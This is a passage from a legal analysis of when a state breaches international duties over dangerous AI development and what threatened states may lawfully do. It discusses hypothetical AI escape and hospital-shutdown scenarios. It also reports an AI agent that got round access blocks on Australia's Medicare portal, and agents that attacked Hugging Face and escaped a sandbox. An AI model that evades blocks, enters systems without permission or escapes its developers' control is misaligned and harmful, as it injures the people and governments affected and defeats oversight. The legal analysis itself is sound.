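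B can argue reasonably for each of the first three claims, but all three must be true of the same duty, and the duties that most clearly cover a catastrophe are not always the ones that A can breach early. The last step is a separate problem because a project may be lawful even if the state supervises it carelessly.

### Finding a duty that covers AI

No treaty in force requires states to prevent the development of dangerous AI, so B has to start with general rules. The no-harm rule is the obvious one, although its leading cases are environmental. The Commission's 2001 prevention articles are limited to physical consequences, and the commentary explains this limit using stored weapons. The articles cover the risk that a stockpile explodes by accident, but not the risk that its owner uses the weapons in a war. B could compare the accidental explosion to an AI system that escapes from its builders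 and shuts down a power grid. A would answer that a training run has no explosive properties. If the system only copied files, the articles would probably not apply.

The rule in Corfu Channel is broader, but it covers only what a state knowingly allows. State A may know that the company is training a large model without knowing that the model will attack anybody.

Legal writers and governments disagree about whether states owe a duty of care over computer networks. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, describe a patchwork of existing obligations to protect others from harmful cyber operations. Kenny (2023) objects that states at the United Nations have agreed to treat cyber due diligence as a voluntary norm, and that too little practice supports a binding duty. The Netherlands said in 2019 that the duty was binding, while the United Kingdom said in 2021 that there was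 not yet enough practice to establish it. Kenny's objection is serious because states that wanted a binding duty could have insisted on it. But a voluntary norm doesn't cancel an obligation that already exists in general law, and nothing in Corfu Channel limits its principle to the sea.

*Governing AI Agents Globally*, published by Just Security and written by members of the Partnership on AI, a policy group, applies the idea to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves using other software. It says that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy such agents, and that qualifier seems about right.

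Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue instead from the precautionary principle and the right to life. Under the precautionary principle, as formulated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They argue that the principle now extends beyond the environment, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology. As evidence against their view, they report that in 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, and that in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative decision that recognised it as a general principle. Extending the principle to AI is therefore a proposal that a court might accept, but no court has done so.

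The right to life is a stronger legal basis. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges most states to protect life against private companies as well as their own officials. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, says in its General Comment 36 (2018) that states must take account of foreseeable threats to people abroad from activities on their territory. The Committee's comments are influential but not binding. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply outside its territory, and China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The duty is therefore weakest against the two states where companies are building most of the strongest AI systems. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law. This is true, but it is less clear that custom includes a duty to protect people in other countries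 from a private company's research.

### Whether that duty can fail before harm occurs

The right to life helps B most on timing. According to Druzin and colleagues, under General Comment 36 a state can violate this right by failing to respond to foreseeable threats to life "even if such threats and situations do not result in loss of life". They add that the threat need not be imminent, citing a complaint by Torres Strait islanders against Australia in which the Committee considered the effects of rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to take protective measures. A would rely on that part of the decision.

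Before any cross-border harm occurs, A can already have breached its duty to assess the risk, and the recent authorities lean towards treating careless supervision as a breach too. B is in a weaker position if A's only duty is the one about computer networks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought a state must stop harmful operations it knows of, but has no general duty to take precautions against operations that nobody has yet planned. On that view, a state can hardly breach the duty during a training run.

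If A's armed forces are building the system, B can also argue that A has breached a duty that applies before deployment. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* deals with this kind of responsibility, which arises when a state develops or acquires a military system without ensuring that it complies with international law. For example, Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies or develops a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. A breaches this duty if it skips the review, even if it never uses the weapon. But the article requires only a review and does not forbid the weapon, and the United States is not a party to the protocol.

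### Proving that A was careless

B also has to prove that A's care was inadequate for this project, and opinion surveys are of limited use for that. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This gives A good reason to find out what the company is doing, but it is not evidence that the company's next model is dangerous, just as the number of deaths in mining does not show that a particular mine is unsafe. A test report in which the company's own staff describe the model breaking out of its test environment would be stronger evidence for B than any survey.

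Such a report is probably in the company's files, where B cannot get it. Druzin and colleagues would therefore require developers to prove that their products are safe, though they concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice refused to reverse it in *Pulp Mills*. They draw on Judge Christopher Weeramantry's 1995 argument, in a dispute over French nuclear tests, that the party creating a threat often holds most of the information about it. That is a good reason for a court to order disclosure, or to draw inferences if A refuses, but a weaker reason to presume that A has been careless.

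B might also cite A's legislative record. In September 2024 the governor of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harms. His veto counts as conduct of the United States because a governor is a state organ. But states have a wide choice of means, and rejecting one bill is not careless if other measures serve the same purpose. California passed a narrower AI safety law a year later. B's case would be much stronger if A had no law on the subject and no official able to inspect the company.

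How much A must spend on prevention is also open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues discuss the legal scholar John McGinnis's argument that regulating AI to prevent uncertain existential risks would sacrifice much more certain benefits. They reply that "cost-effective" measures are the cheapest ones that achieve the necessary protection, and that the phrase does not call for weighing protection against economic benefits. Even if McGinnis is right, his argument has little force against a modest safeguard such as testing a model before approving it, which costs far less than abandoning the model. B can therefore prove more easily that A should have required a test than that A should have stopped the company.

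### From a careless state to an unlawful project

Suppose a court agrees with B that A is in breach because it approved the training run without requiring a test of whether the model could get out of its test environment. A can end the breach by ordering the test. If the model passes, or the company fixes whatever problems the test reveals, the work can continue.

A breached its duty by failing to require the test. That breach does not make the training run unlawful, just as Uruguay's failure to consult Argentina did not make the pulp mill unlawful. International law also does not generally impose duties on the company, so "the project is unlawful" can only mean that A must not carry it out or allow it. B has shown that A allowed the project on inadequate terms, but that does not prove that A had a duty not to allow it at all.

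If the rule makes an assessment a condition of starting work, A commits a breach by letting the company start without one. B can then demand that A suspend the project until the assessment is complete. The suspension may be valuable to B, but it is temporary, because A can satisfy the rule and let the company resume.

The project would be unlawful for longer if no safeguard could make it acceptably safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this view of superintelligence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They think nobody, including regulators, knows how to make such a system reliably pursue human values, so the only acceptable course is not to build it yet. If a court agreed, reasonable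 care would require stopping the work.

This version of the argument is valid, but its premise is much harder to prove than the lack of a test. The court would have to find that the company's model was likely to become superintelligent, or comparably dangerous, and that no precaution available to A would be enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how great the danger is and how hard the problem is to solve. International judges would be reluctant to rule against a government on such a question if it had taken expert advice and reached a different conclusion.

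### Which event the duty covers

An AI project might produce several events that A could have a duty to prevent, and it could stop after any of them.

| Event | What it involves | Existing duties |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | A model capable of mass harm finishes training | No general duty to prevent it; a review if it is a weapon |
| Escape | Copies run where the developer cannot stop them | No rule about escape as such; perhaps the right to life |
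| Intrusion | The system enters foreign computers without permission | A disputed duty, probably limited to serious effects |
| Mass harm | The system kills or injures many people abroad | The no-harm rule, Corfu Channel and the right to life, if they extend to AI |

Existing law therefore deals best with actual damage, the event B least wants to wait for. This is to be expected, because the rules developed out of disputes over such damage.

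Completion would also be hard to date. A company may continue to train a model after releasing it, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. The model may therefore have acquired the dangerous ability weeks before anyone noticed. A finished model in storage also harms nobody, and the company can still delete it.

Escape seems a better candidate, because the developer loses the ability to correct its mistake. But no existing rule defines escape, and the ordinary meaning covers both a system that runs on an outside server for an hour before its developer shuts it down and one that copies itself to thousands of machines in dozens of countries. If the system needed unauthorised access to the outside machines, the escape is also an intrusion, and B could at least invoke the disputed duty about networks. If it rented the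 machines with a stolen credit card, B might be able to complain only of ordinary fraud.

### From approval to catastrophe

Suppose there is no AI treaty and the no-harm rule covers harm from AI. The company has told A's regulator that its planned model might attack other computers. A competent assessment would have found a fault in the controls, and A could have had it repaired.

| Date | What happens | What A has breached | What A has not breached |
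|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2028 | A approves training without an assessment | Its duty to assess the risk | Any duty to prevent a later event |
| 20 June 2028 | The unfinished model enters a ministry's server in B and copies some files | A duty to prevent intrusions, if A owes one that covers this | Its duty to prevent mass harm |
| 1 September 2028 | Training is complete | Nothing new | Its duty to prevent mass harm |
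| 10 January 2029 | A allows the company to release the model, still without an assessment | Its duty to assess the release | Its duty to prevent mass harm |
| 2 March 2029 | The system cuts off power to hospitals in B and thousands die | Its duty to prevent mass harm | – |

The table uses the later date for the no-harm rule. If careless supervision is itself a breach, A has also been in breach of that rule since 3 April 2028. B would then be entitled to demand proper supervision, and not just an assessment, for eleven more months.

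If, in July, B sends A the server logs from the June intrusion, A has a concrete warning about this model and can no longer call the danger theoretical. If A learns in August that the model is about to enter another of B's networks and does not warn B, A would probably commit a further breach under Corfu Channel.

Suppose instead that A responds in July with a thorough assessment, has the fault repaired and sends inspectors every month. The system causes the same deaths in March because of a different fault that no expert could have found. A failed to assess the risk between April and July 2028, but it has probably not breached its duty to prevent the deaths, since it took reasonable care by the time it mattered.

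Under the test of predetermination in the Danube case, the release in January might begin the final breach if it made the deaths practically certain and nobody could recall the system. In the example, though, the company could still have switched the system off in February, so the breach begins on 2 March. The answer might be different if the system had copied itself beyond recall on 20 February while already carrying out the attack.

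### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent entered a foreign government's computer system without permission. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was using the agent to research public spending on medicines. On 18 June the agent visited a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked the agent from certain information, and the agent got round the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

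OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, twelve weeks later. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the situation unacceptable. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that Australia conveyed its "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Australia complained to a company about unauthorised access and late notice, and neither Cyprus Mail nor Information Age reports any allegation that the United States had broken international law.

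Australia would have had trouble making that allegation. The agent's conduct was not the conduct of the United States, because OpenAI is a private company and there is no sign that the government directed the research. Just Security says that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. This is right about a private company's agent but too broad as a general rule. If a US government department had been running the agent, the intrusion would probably have been the department's own act, even if the agent had exceeded its instructions.

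That leaves the possibility that the United States failed to supervise OpenAI. Australia would first have needed a binding duty that covers intrusions into data, and Kenny denies that one exists. The *Tallinn Manual*'s version of the duty requires serious adverse consequences, and Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Australia would also have had to show that American officials knew or should have known of the danger before 18 June, and that reasonable supervision would have included a step they did not take. Nothing that the two governments or OpenAI have published establishes this.

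If OpenAI knew of the intrusion and said nothing for weeks, that may be a good reason to criticise the company. But a duty on the United States to warn Australia would depend on what the American government knew. Corfu Channel also concerned a danger that still lay ahead of the ships, whereas on the published facts the agent's intrusion was over.

Australia could not rely on the unauthorised entry into its government computers on 18 June to show that the United States had breached a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe, because that duty concerns mass harm. Similarly, a theft from an embassy's courtyard does not put the host state in breach of a duty to prevent an attack on the embassy. If a treaty had required the United States to prevent any unauthorised entry into Australian government computers, the United States might have been in breach on 18 June, even though no patient suffered.

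The answer would be different if the intrusion had been the first part of the larger event. If an agent opens the Medicare portal to get into hospital systems and then shuts them down, one could treat the whole operation as a single attack that began at the portal. But the agent in June was looking for statistics, and nothing connects its visit to a wider attack. The two are not one event just because both involve an AI system acting without permission.

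The Medicare incident could not support a claim alone, but it could help support a later one as evidence of risk. After September 2026 the American authorities can hardly deny that an agent on a routine research task may break into a foreign government's website. If they require nothing of the developer of a similar agent, and that agent later causes serious harm abroad, a court would probably think that the authorities should have foreseen the harm.

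In July OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, points out that Hugging Face is based in the United States. The no-harm rule does not cover damage that one American company does to another on American territory. Foreign governments might have a complaint if the attack seriously harmed customers abroad. At the time of the note, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data.

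The note also identifies a gap in criminal law that could matter more for state responsibility. The offence in section 1 of the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure access to a program or data and to know that the access is unauthorised. HSF Kramer thinks it is less clear how such offences apply to an agent's acts. If nobody at the company intended the intrusion, there may be no offender. A host state with the same gap, and no other rule requiring developers to control their agents, could be accused of having inadequate laws. It could answer that accusation by passing a better law, without shutting down the developer.

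### When nobody is left to complain

The event requirement presupposes that someone survives the event to invoke the breach. When a mob murders an ambassador, the state that sent him can still demand reparation. If an AI system kills nearly everyone, or destroys every government able to object, the breach begins when no one is left to invoke it. A duty that a rival can breach only by letting the catastrophe happen is therefore of no use to a state that fears such a system.

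Small island states made a similar complaint about climate science. Druzin and colleagues quote Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, who said in 1991 that his country could not wait for conclusive evidence because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

Part of the answer is that A's duty binds it long before the catastrophe, and that B can complain at once if A has not done an assessment, or has failed to protect life where it has a duty to do so. This helps B when A is willing to listen. But if A refuses to do anything beyond the assessment, B may have only a minor breach to rely on.

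The date of breach affects what B may lawfully do in response, so it matters even if an earlier date would not stop the project. Serbia was under binding orders for more than two years before Srebrenica, and they did not prevent the massacre there, but any legal rule can fail to prevent what it forbids.

A better defence of the rule is that one state's fear is a poor test of whether another has breached a duty. Any government can describe a catastrophe that a rival's technology could cause, and if fear were the test, describing a worse catastrophe would make the supposed breach earlier. States have faced this problem with nuclear weapons for decades. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted that those weapons could destroy all civilisation but still found no comprehensive ban on them in treaty or custom. States that wanted to prevent others from acquiring them had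 to negotiate treaties.

The nuclear precedent explains the law, but the result is still not reassuring. The possibility of extinction seems a good reason to read an ambiguous duty as one of continuous care, as the European Court of Human Rights does with the right to life. But it does not justify ignoring a rule's plain requirement that an event occur before there is a breach. States that want the breach to come earlier can agree to a duty to prevent an earlier event.

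### Treaties that would apply before release

The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, adopted in May 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty aimed at making the use of AI systems fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

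The convention contains little that B could use against an unfinished project. Under Article 16(4), each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party that never considers the question is in breach even if no event occurs, but one that considers it and decides against a ban has complied. Article 16(4) also concerns uses of AI, not training. Article 3 excludes national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so B would have to show that the company's tests could do so.

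States also have some choice about how to deal with private companies. According to the Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies, and the European Union that it will do so through its own AI Act. Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures".

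The convention is not yet in force. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, entry into force requires five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member of the Council, so at least three Council members still have to ratify. Signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join.

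Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would restrict AI training directly. Under Article I, a party does not develop superintelligence itself and "prohibits and prevents" its development by others within its jurisdiction. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so Article IV instead limits the computation used in training, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetical operations. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Unauthorised development that breaks these limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated aims.

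These limits would solve much of B's problem with dates. If A conducts a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it breaches the ban at the latest when the count passes 10²⁴, a fifth of the way through. It is in breach earlier if it fails to report the run, because a report is due before training starts. The limits are also low enough to cover existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would allow unmonitored clusters with no more capacity than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. At full speed such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so anyone who wanted to break the ban faster would need equipment that is harder to hide.

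If a company in A did the training, Article 14(3) could still apply to A's duty to prevent it, but the event to be prevented would be the prohibited training run, not the catastrophe. A might plead that it had inspected carefully and that the company had deceived it. The draft does not mention best efforts, so B would argue that "prevents" is an absolute promise. The negotiators would do well to state in the text whether the duty is absolute or requires only best efforts.

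The treaty's numerical limit would also become less protective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would reach the level that now takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A could then allow a dangerous project without exceeding the limit. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research and letting a technical body lower the threshold, but A would not be in breach of the numerical limit until the threshold was lowered.

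Under Article XI of the draft, an Executive Council would decide whether a party has violated the agreement. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and act by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. A breach would still exist in law without such a finding, but B would have to establish it some other way.

Two other papers contain similar provisions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an earlier draft of a moratorium on dangerous AI development, partly modelled on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces a treaty article very close to MIRI's, with the firmer wording "shall not develop". It also examines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and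 Nate Soares argue for such a ban. It finds that they support the claim that superintelligence is dangerous much more fully than the claims that a treaty is the best remedy and that states must conclude one now.

No state is bound by any of these drafts, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. The drafts give A only a weak argument that current law allows the company's project. A could say that nobody would draft a ban that already existed, but private researchers wrote the drafts, and states often put existing customary rules into treaties. The drafts don't help B either, because until A accepts such a ban, B has to rely on duties that mostly require A to supervise the project rather than stop it.

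## What a threatened state may do before the event

A countermeasure, such as B's suspension of a trade agreement, is lawful only as a response to a wrongful act that another state has already committed. The International Court of Justice held this in paragraph 83 of its 1997 judgment on the Danube dams, and the International Law Commission calls the earlier wrongful act a "fundamental prerequisite" in its commentary on Article 49. At the 1930 conference in The Hague, every state that responded on the point already thought a prior wrongful act was necessary for reprisals, as lawyers then called countermeasures.

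According to the International Law Commission, a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", and B would itself be responsible if A turned out to have committed no breach, even if B honestly believed that A had. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, agrees that the test is objective but mentions suggestions that a state's good faith might count in its favour. The risk is considerable because the law on careless supervision is unsettled. B might act on Joan Donoghue's view that a state can breach its duty before any harm occurs, and then lose before judges who think that harm is necessary.

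### If A owes only a duty to prevent the catastrophe

If A has assessed the project, consulted B and supervised the company with reasonable care, the only duty it could still breach is the duty to prevent mass harm. That harm has not happened, so B cannot take countermeasures, however dangerous it thinks the model is. Hungary would have faced the same obstacle in early 1992, since the Court later found that Czechoslovakia committed no wrongful act until it diverted the Danube that October.

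This follows from the purpose of countermeasures as well as the wording of Article 49. Countermeasures exist to make a state end its wrongful act or repair the injury, and A does not yet owe B either. B would gain the right to take them only when the event occurred, which might be soon enough for a chemical leak but not for a disaster that nobody could stop once it began.

### If A has skipped the assessment

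B is in a better position if A approved the training run without carrying out the assessment it owed B. That omission is already a breach, and B can respond to it as the injured state.

B would have more difficulty relying on A's duty to protect the right to life, which A can also breach before anyone dies. A owes that duty to all the parties to the human rights treaty together, so B would have to show that the breach specially affected B, perhaps because B's own people were in danger. The ILC Articles leave open whether states that are not specially affected may take countermeasures over such a breach. Dias finds growing support for allowing them to do so, but not yet enough evidence that customary law permits it.

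Even when an assessment is missing, Article 49 lets B press A only to carry it out and, if the rule makes the assessment a condition of starting work, to suspend the run in the meantime. Once A has complied, B must resume performing its own obligations. For example, if B has a treaty duty to share satellite data with A, it could stop sending the data until A delivers the assessment. This gives A a reason to comply, and B can easily start sending the data again.

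Permanently disabling the project would go beyond this purpose, because B would be taking something from A that B had no right to demand. Under Article 49(3), countermeasures must as far as possible allow the state taking them to resume its obligations afterwards. The International Law Commission warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment, which is not a lawful purpose of countermeasures.

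Dias points out that the duty to choose reversible measures is not absolute. A state must prefer a reversible measure if it can choose between effective measures, but sometimes it has no such choice. This flexibility would not help B much here, because B has other ways to press A for a report.

B could make a better argument for a temporary interruption. Article 49 covers measures to "induce" compliance, and Dias argues that this can include acting directly to stop the breach. If A must not let the run proceed without an assessment, B could say it was only enforcing the pause that A already owed. But B would have to interrupt the run without force or lasting damage, and let the work restart after a proper assessment. A government that thinks the finished model could destroy it is unlikely to want the work to restart.

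Proportionality is another obstacle. Article 51 requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights at stake. A 1978 arbitration between France and the United States shows that the two sides' losses need not match. France had refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on its flights from the west coast, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal found that this was not clearly disproportionate, because the dispute also involved important questions of principle. B could similarly argue that a duty to assess a possible catastrophe matters more than most procedural duties.

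The Danube case is less favourable to B. Hungary's abandonment of the joint project was a much more serious breach than failing to produce a report, yet the Court still found Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the Danube. If the diversion went too far, ending a major technology project over a missing assessment almost certainly would too. The scale of the feared catastrophe makes the missing assessment more serious, but Article 51 starts from the injury B has already suffered, which does not include the catastrophe.

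Article 52 also requires B first to call on A to comply, then to notify A of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. B may skip the notice and the offer if it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights. The demand does not need a special form, and Dias thinks even a general public condemnation might be enough. She reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica would drop the demand in exceptional cyber cases that need an urgent response, but in her view the law has not changed that far. Even if a state could skip the demand during a fast-moving attack, it makes little sense to interfere secretly with a project over a missing assessment, since A would not know what B wanted it to do.

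If A then carries out the assessment late, it may owe B only satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach. That was roughly the position in *Pulp Mills*, where Argentina received a declaration. The International Law Commission thinks a state that has stopped its wrongful act and offered compensation could hardly ever properly face countermeasures just for failing to give satisfaction as well.

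Countermeasures may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or infringe the inviolability of diplomats and embassies. They excuse only breaches of obligations owed to the responsible state. If the company trains its model in a datacentre in state C, and B's interference there breaches an obligation to C, A's wrongdoing does not excuse that breach. A treaty may also restrict countermeasures. Under the rules of the World Trade Organization, for example, B needs authorisation before it suspends trade concessions in response to a breach of those rules.

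### Anticipatory countermeasures in cyberspace

An anticipatory countermeasure is one a state takes because it expects a breach. The case for allowing them is that a cyberattack can be over in seconds, so a state that waits may have nothing left to stop. Dias rejects them because a state may take countermeasures only after the wrongful act has happened. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also treats countermeasures as reactive.

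Dias allows a narrow exception for linked operations. Some attacks consist of many small ones, such as a flood of traffic from thousands of computers that overwhelms a website. Once the first part has happened, a state might treat it and the parts still to come as one continuing wrongful act and respond to that. She would consider whether the same state is responsible for all the parts and how closely they are connected in time and cause. She cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* and a 2021 British statement in support.

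The exception would help B if A's intelligence service had begun a series of unlawful operations against B's hospitals and was about to launch the next. It doesn't cover a training run that B expects to produce a dangerous model, because no series has begun. B also can't count a private agent's intrusion into one of B's websites as the start of a series, unless A was responsible for the intrusion and it belonged to the same operation.

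*Scenario 06*, a worked example from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, deals with a state that failed to respond to another's request for assistance. It first considers whether this failure breached a duty of due diligence or a treaty duty about air traffic control, and then whether the other state's response was a lawful countermeasure. B would likewise have to establish a breach before it could justify its own response as a countermeasure.

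In their published positions, governments disagree more about procedure than about the need for a breach. Finland comes closest to questioning the usual order. It observed in 2020 that a state may be able to identify who was behind an operation only afterwards, whereas countermeasures should normally be taken while the wrongful act is going on. Finland's point concerns proof of an attack already under way, and Dias still requires attribution before countermeasures. She cites no government that claims a general right to act before any breach. Brazil, China and Cuba have objected to any countermeasures in cyberspace.

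By 2026 governments also disagreed about what counts as a breach, which could matter more in practice. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, July 2026) divides them into three camps. France and the African Union, which has 55 member states, regard any unauthorised access by a state to another's computer systems as a violation of sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, Japan and most Western governments treat it as a violation only if it has some effect, such as physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in this field, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

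On the first view, B could respond to an intrusion by A's government as soon as it happened, even if it did no damage. That is much earlier than on the other views, but A must still have entered B's systems. A training run inside A's own territory does not violate B's sovereignty on any of these views.

Experts are preparing a third edition of the *Tallinn Manual*. A workshop report from the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) records significant discussion of due diligence and collective countermeasures, and states that the result will be academic work, not law. The new edition could influence governments but could not by itself give B a right to act early.

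### Interference that may break no rule

B might not need a countermeasure if its interference were already lawful. Corn and Jensen (2023), two American former military lawyers, make a case of this kind in *“Attacking” Big Data*, which examines whether the United States could use digital sabotage to slow China's AI development. They say they are not advocating such sabotage.

A summary in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, considers three possible grounds for interfering with another state's AI development. The first is self-defence, which requires an actual or imminent armed attack, and the summary judges AI development extremely unlikely to qualify. The second is countermeasures, which require a prior breach, and the summary concludes that China's research does not normally amount to unlawful intervention in American affairs. The third is that some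 interference breaks no rule, because it falls below the threshold of force and does not coerce the other state.

Of these grounds, only countermeasures require A to have already committed a breach. On the view that the Lieber Institute piece adopts, self-defence may begin before an attack, but only if the attack is imminent. If B's interference is lawful, A's conduct is irrelevant, just as B does not need an excuse to stop buying A's wine. Corn and Jensen therefore accept the usual limits on countermeasures but dispute whether B needs to rely on them.

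Their conclusion is plausible for some minor interference, but it depends on contested law. They say that no rule forbids digital sabotage as such, and they compare it to espionage. Their summary covers force and intervention but does not settle whether unauthorised access violates sovereignty. The African Union's view is that it does, which would mean that almost any operation inside A's networks needs an excuse. The effects-based view would allow more operations, although one that stopped a system from working could still be unlawful. The British view would allow the most operations of the three.

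Kurosaki thinks that custom is moving towards the African Union's view, because governments increasingly treat AI systems as national assets that need protection. He answers the objection that China and Russia also break into foreign networks by pointing out that a state which denies its intrusions does not claim a right to commit them. This is a good reply, but the United States and the United Kingdom still do not accept the African Union's view. As he accepts, a majority of states cannot create a customary rule just by voting for it, and the practice of the states most affected matters.

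Sabotage by B may also breach the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another in matters that the other may decide for itself. Which technology to develop is normally such a matter. The Lieber Institute piece treats the intended outcome as decisive, so interference may be coercive if its purpose is to dictate the other state's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Sabotage meant to deter rivals from building superintelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, has something close to that purpose. The more clearly B tells A to abandon the project or face further disruption, the weaker its claim that it is not coercing A.

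A state that adopts the permissive view must also accept that view when others interfere with its own projects. Kurosaki gives the example of AI that the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia develop together for their armed forces. If a rival corrupted it or copied its training data, the United Kingdom would have no clear basis for calling the intrusion a violation of sovereignty, or for taking countermeasures on that ground. B could therefore successfully defend its own sabotage but lose most of its legal remedies if A responded in kind.

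### Protest, pressure and courts

B can protest at any time, and a protest that describes the danger in detail puts A on notice of it. B can also ask for an assessment or a meeting, and a refusal may itself breach a duty to assess or consult.

Lawyers call unfriendly but lawful acts *retorsion*. The International Law Commission (2001) gives embargoes, the withdrawal of voluntary aid and restrictions on diplomatic contacts as examples. B could expel some of A's diplomats, refuse visas to the company's staff or stop selling it chips. B could do so even if A had not breached any duty, provided B had not promised A otherwise. An embargo that conflicted with a trade treaty would need another justification, such as the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

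These measures are lawful but may be ineffective. Kurosaki notes that the United States has used sanctions and indictments against state-linked hackers for more than a decade, and that they penalize hacking after it happens but do not protect the asset. An embargo on equipment that A cannot make itself could be more effective, because it might delay the project before any harm occurred. It would be much less effective if A already had the equipment or could buy it elsewhere.

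B can also go to court before a breach if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction. Finland did so when it asked for a declaration that the Danish bridge would be unlawful. B could also seek an interim order, as states have done in the genocide cases. Finland's request for one failed.

A state may not take countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased and a competent court is dealing with the dispute. The International Law Commission regards interim orders as serving essentially the same function as countermeasures. The right to take countermeasures returns if the other state does not cooperate with the court. For example, if a court ordered A to deliver an independent assessment by 1 June and A missed the date, B could consider countermeasures to enforce the order.

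B would have difficulty getting A into court. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so B would need a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction over the dispute.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity is the only plea in the ILC Articles that might excuse B's interference before A has done anything wrong, without an armed attack or A's consent. Under Article 25 (Centre for International Law text), B's act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". It must not seriously impair an essential interest of A or of the international community as a whole. B cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the obligation it would breach excludes the plea.

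The survival of B's population is plainly an essential interest, and its destruction would be a grave peril, but imminence is harder to prove. When Hungary pleaded necessity to justify abandoning its works on the Danube, the Court held that a peril must be more than a possibility. It accepted that a distant peril could be imminent if it was already certain and inevitable, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain. The Commission's commentary on Article 25 allows some scientific uncertainty, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. B would therefore need evidence about this particular model, as it would to prove carelessness.

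B would also have to show that no other measure would work, including negotiation, an embargo or better defences for its own networks. If B was racing to build a similar system, A could reply that B had helped to create the danger. A could also argue that the project was essential to its own security, and a court would then have to decide whether B's interference seriously impaired that interest.

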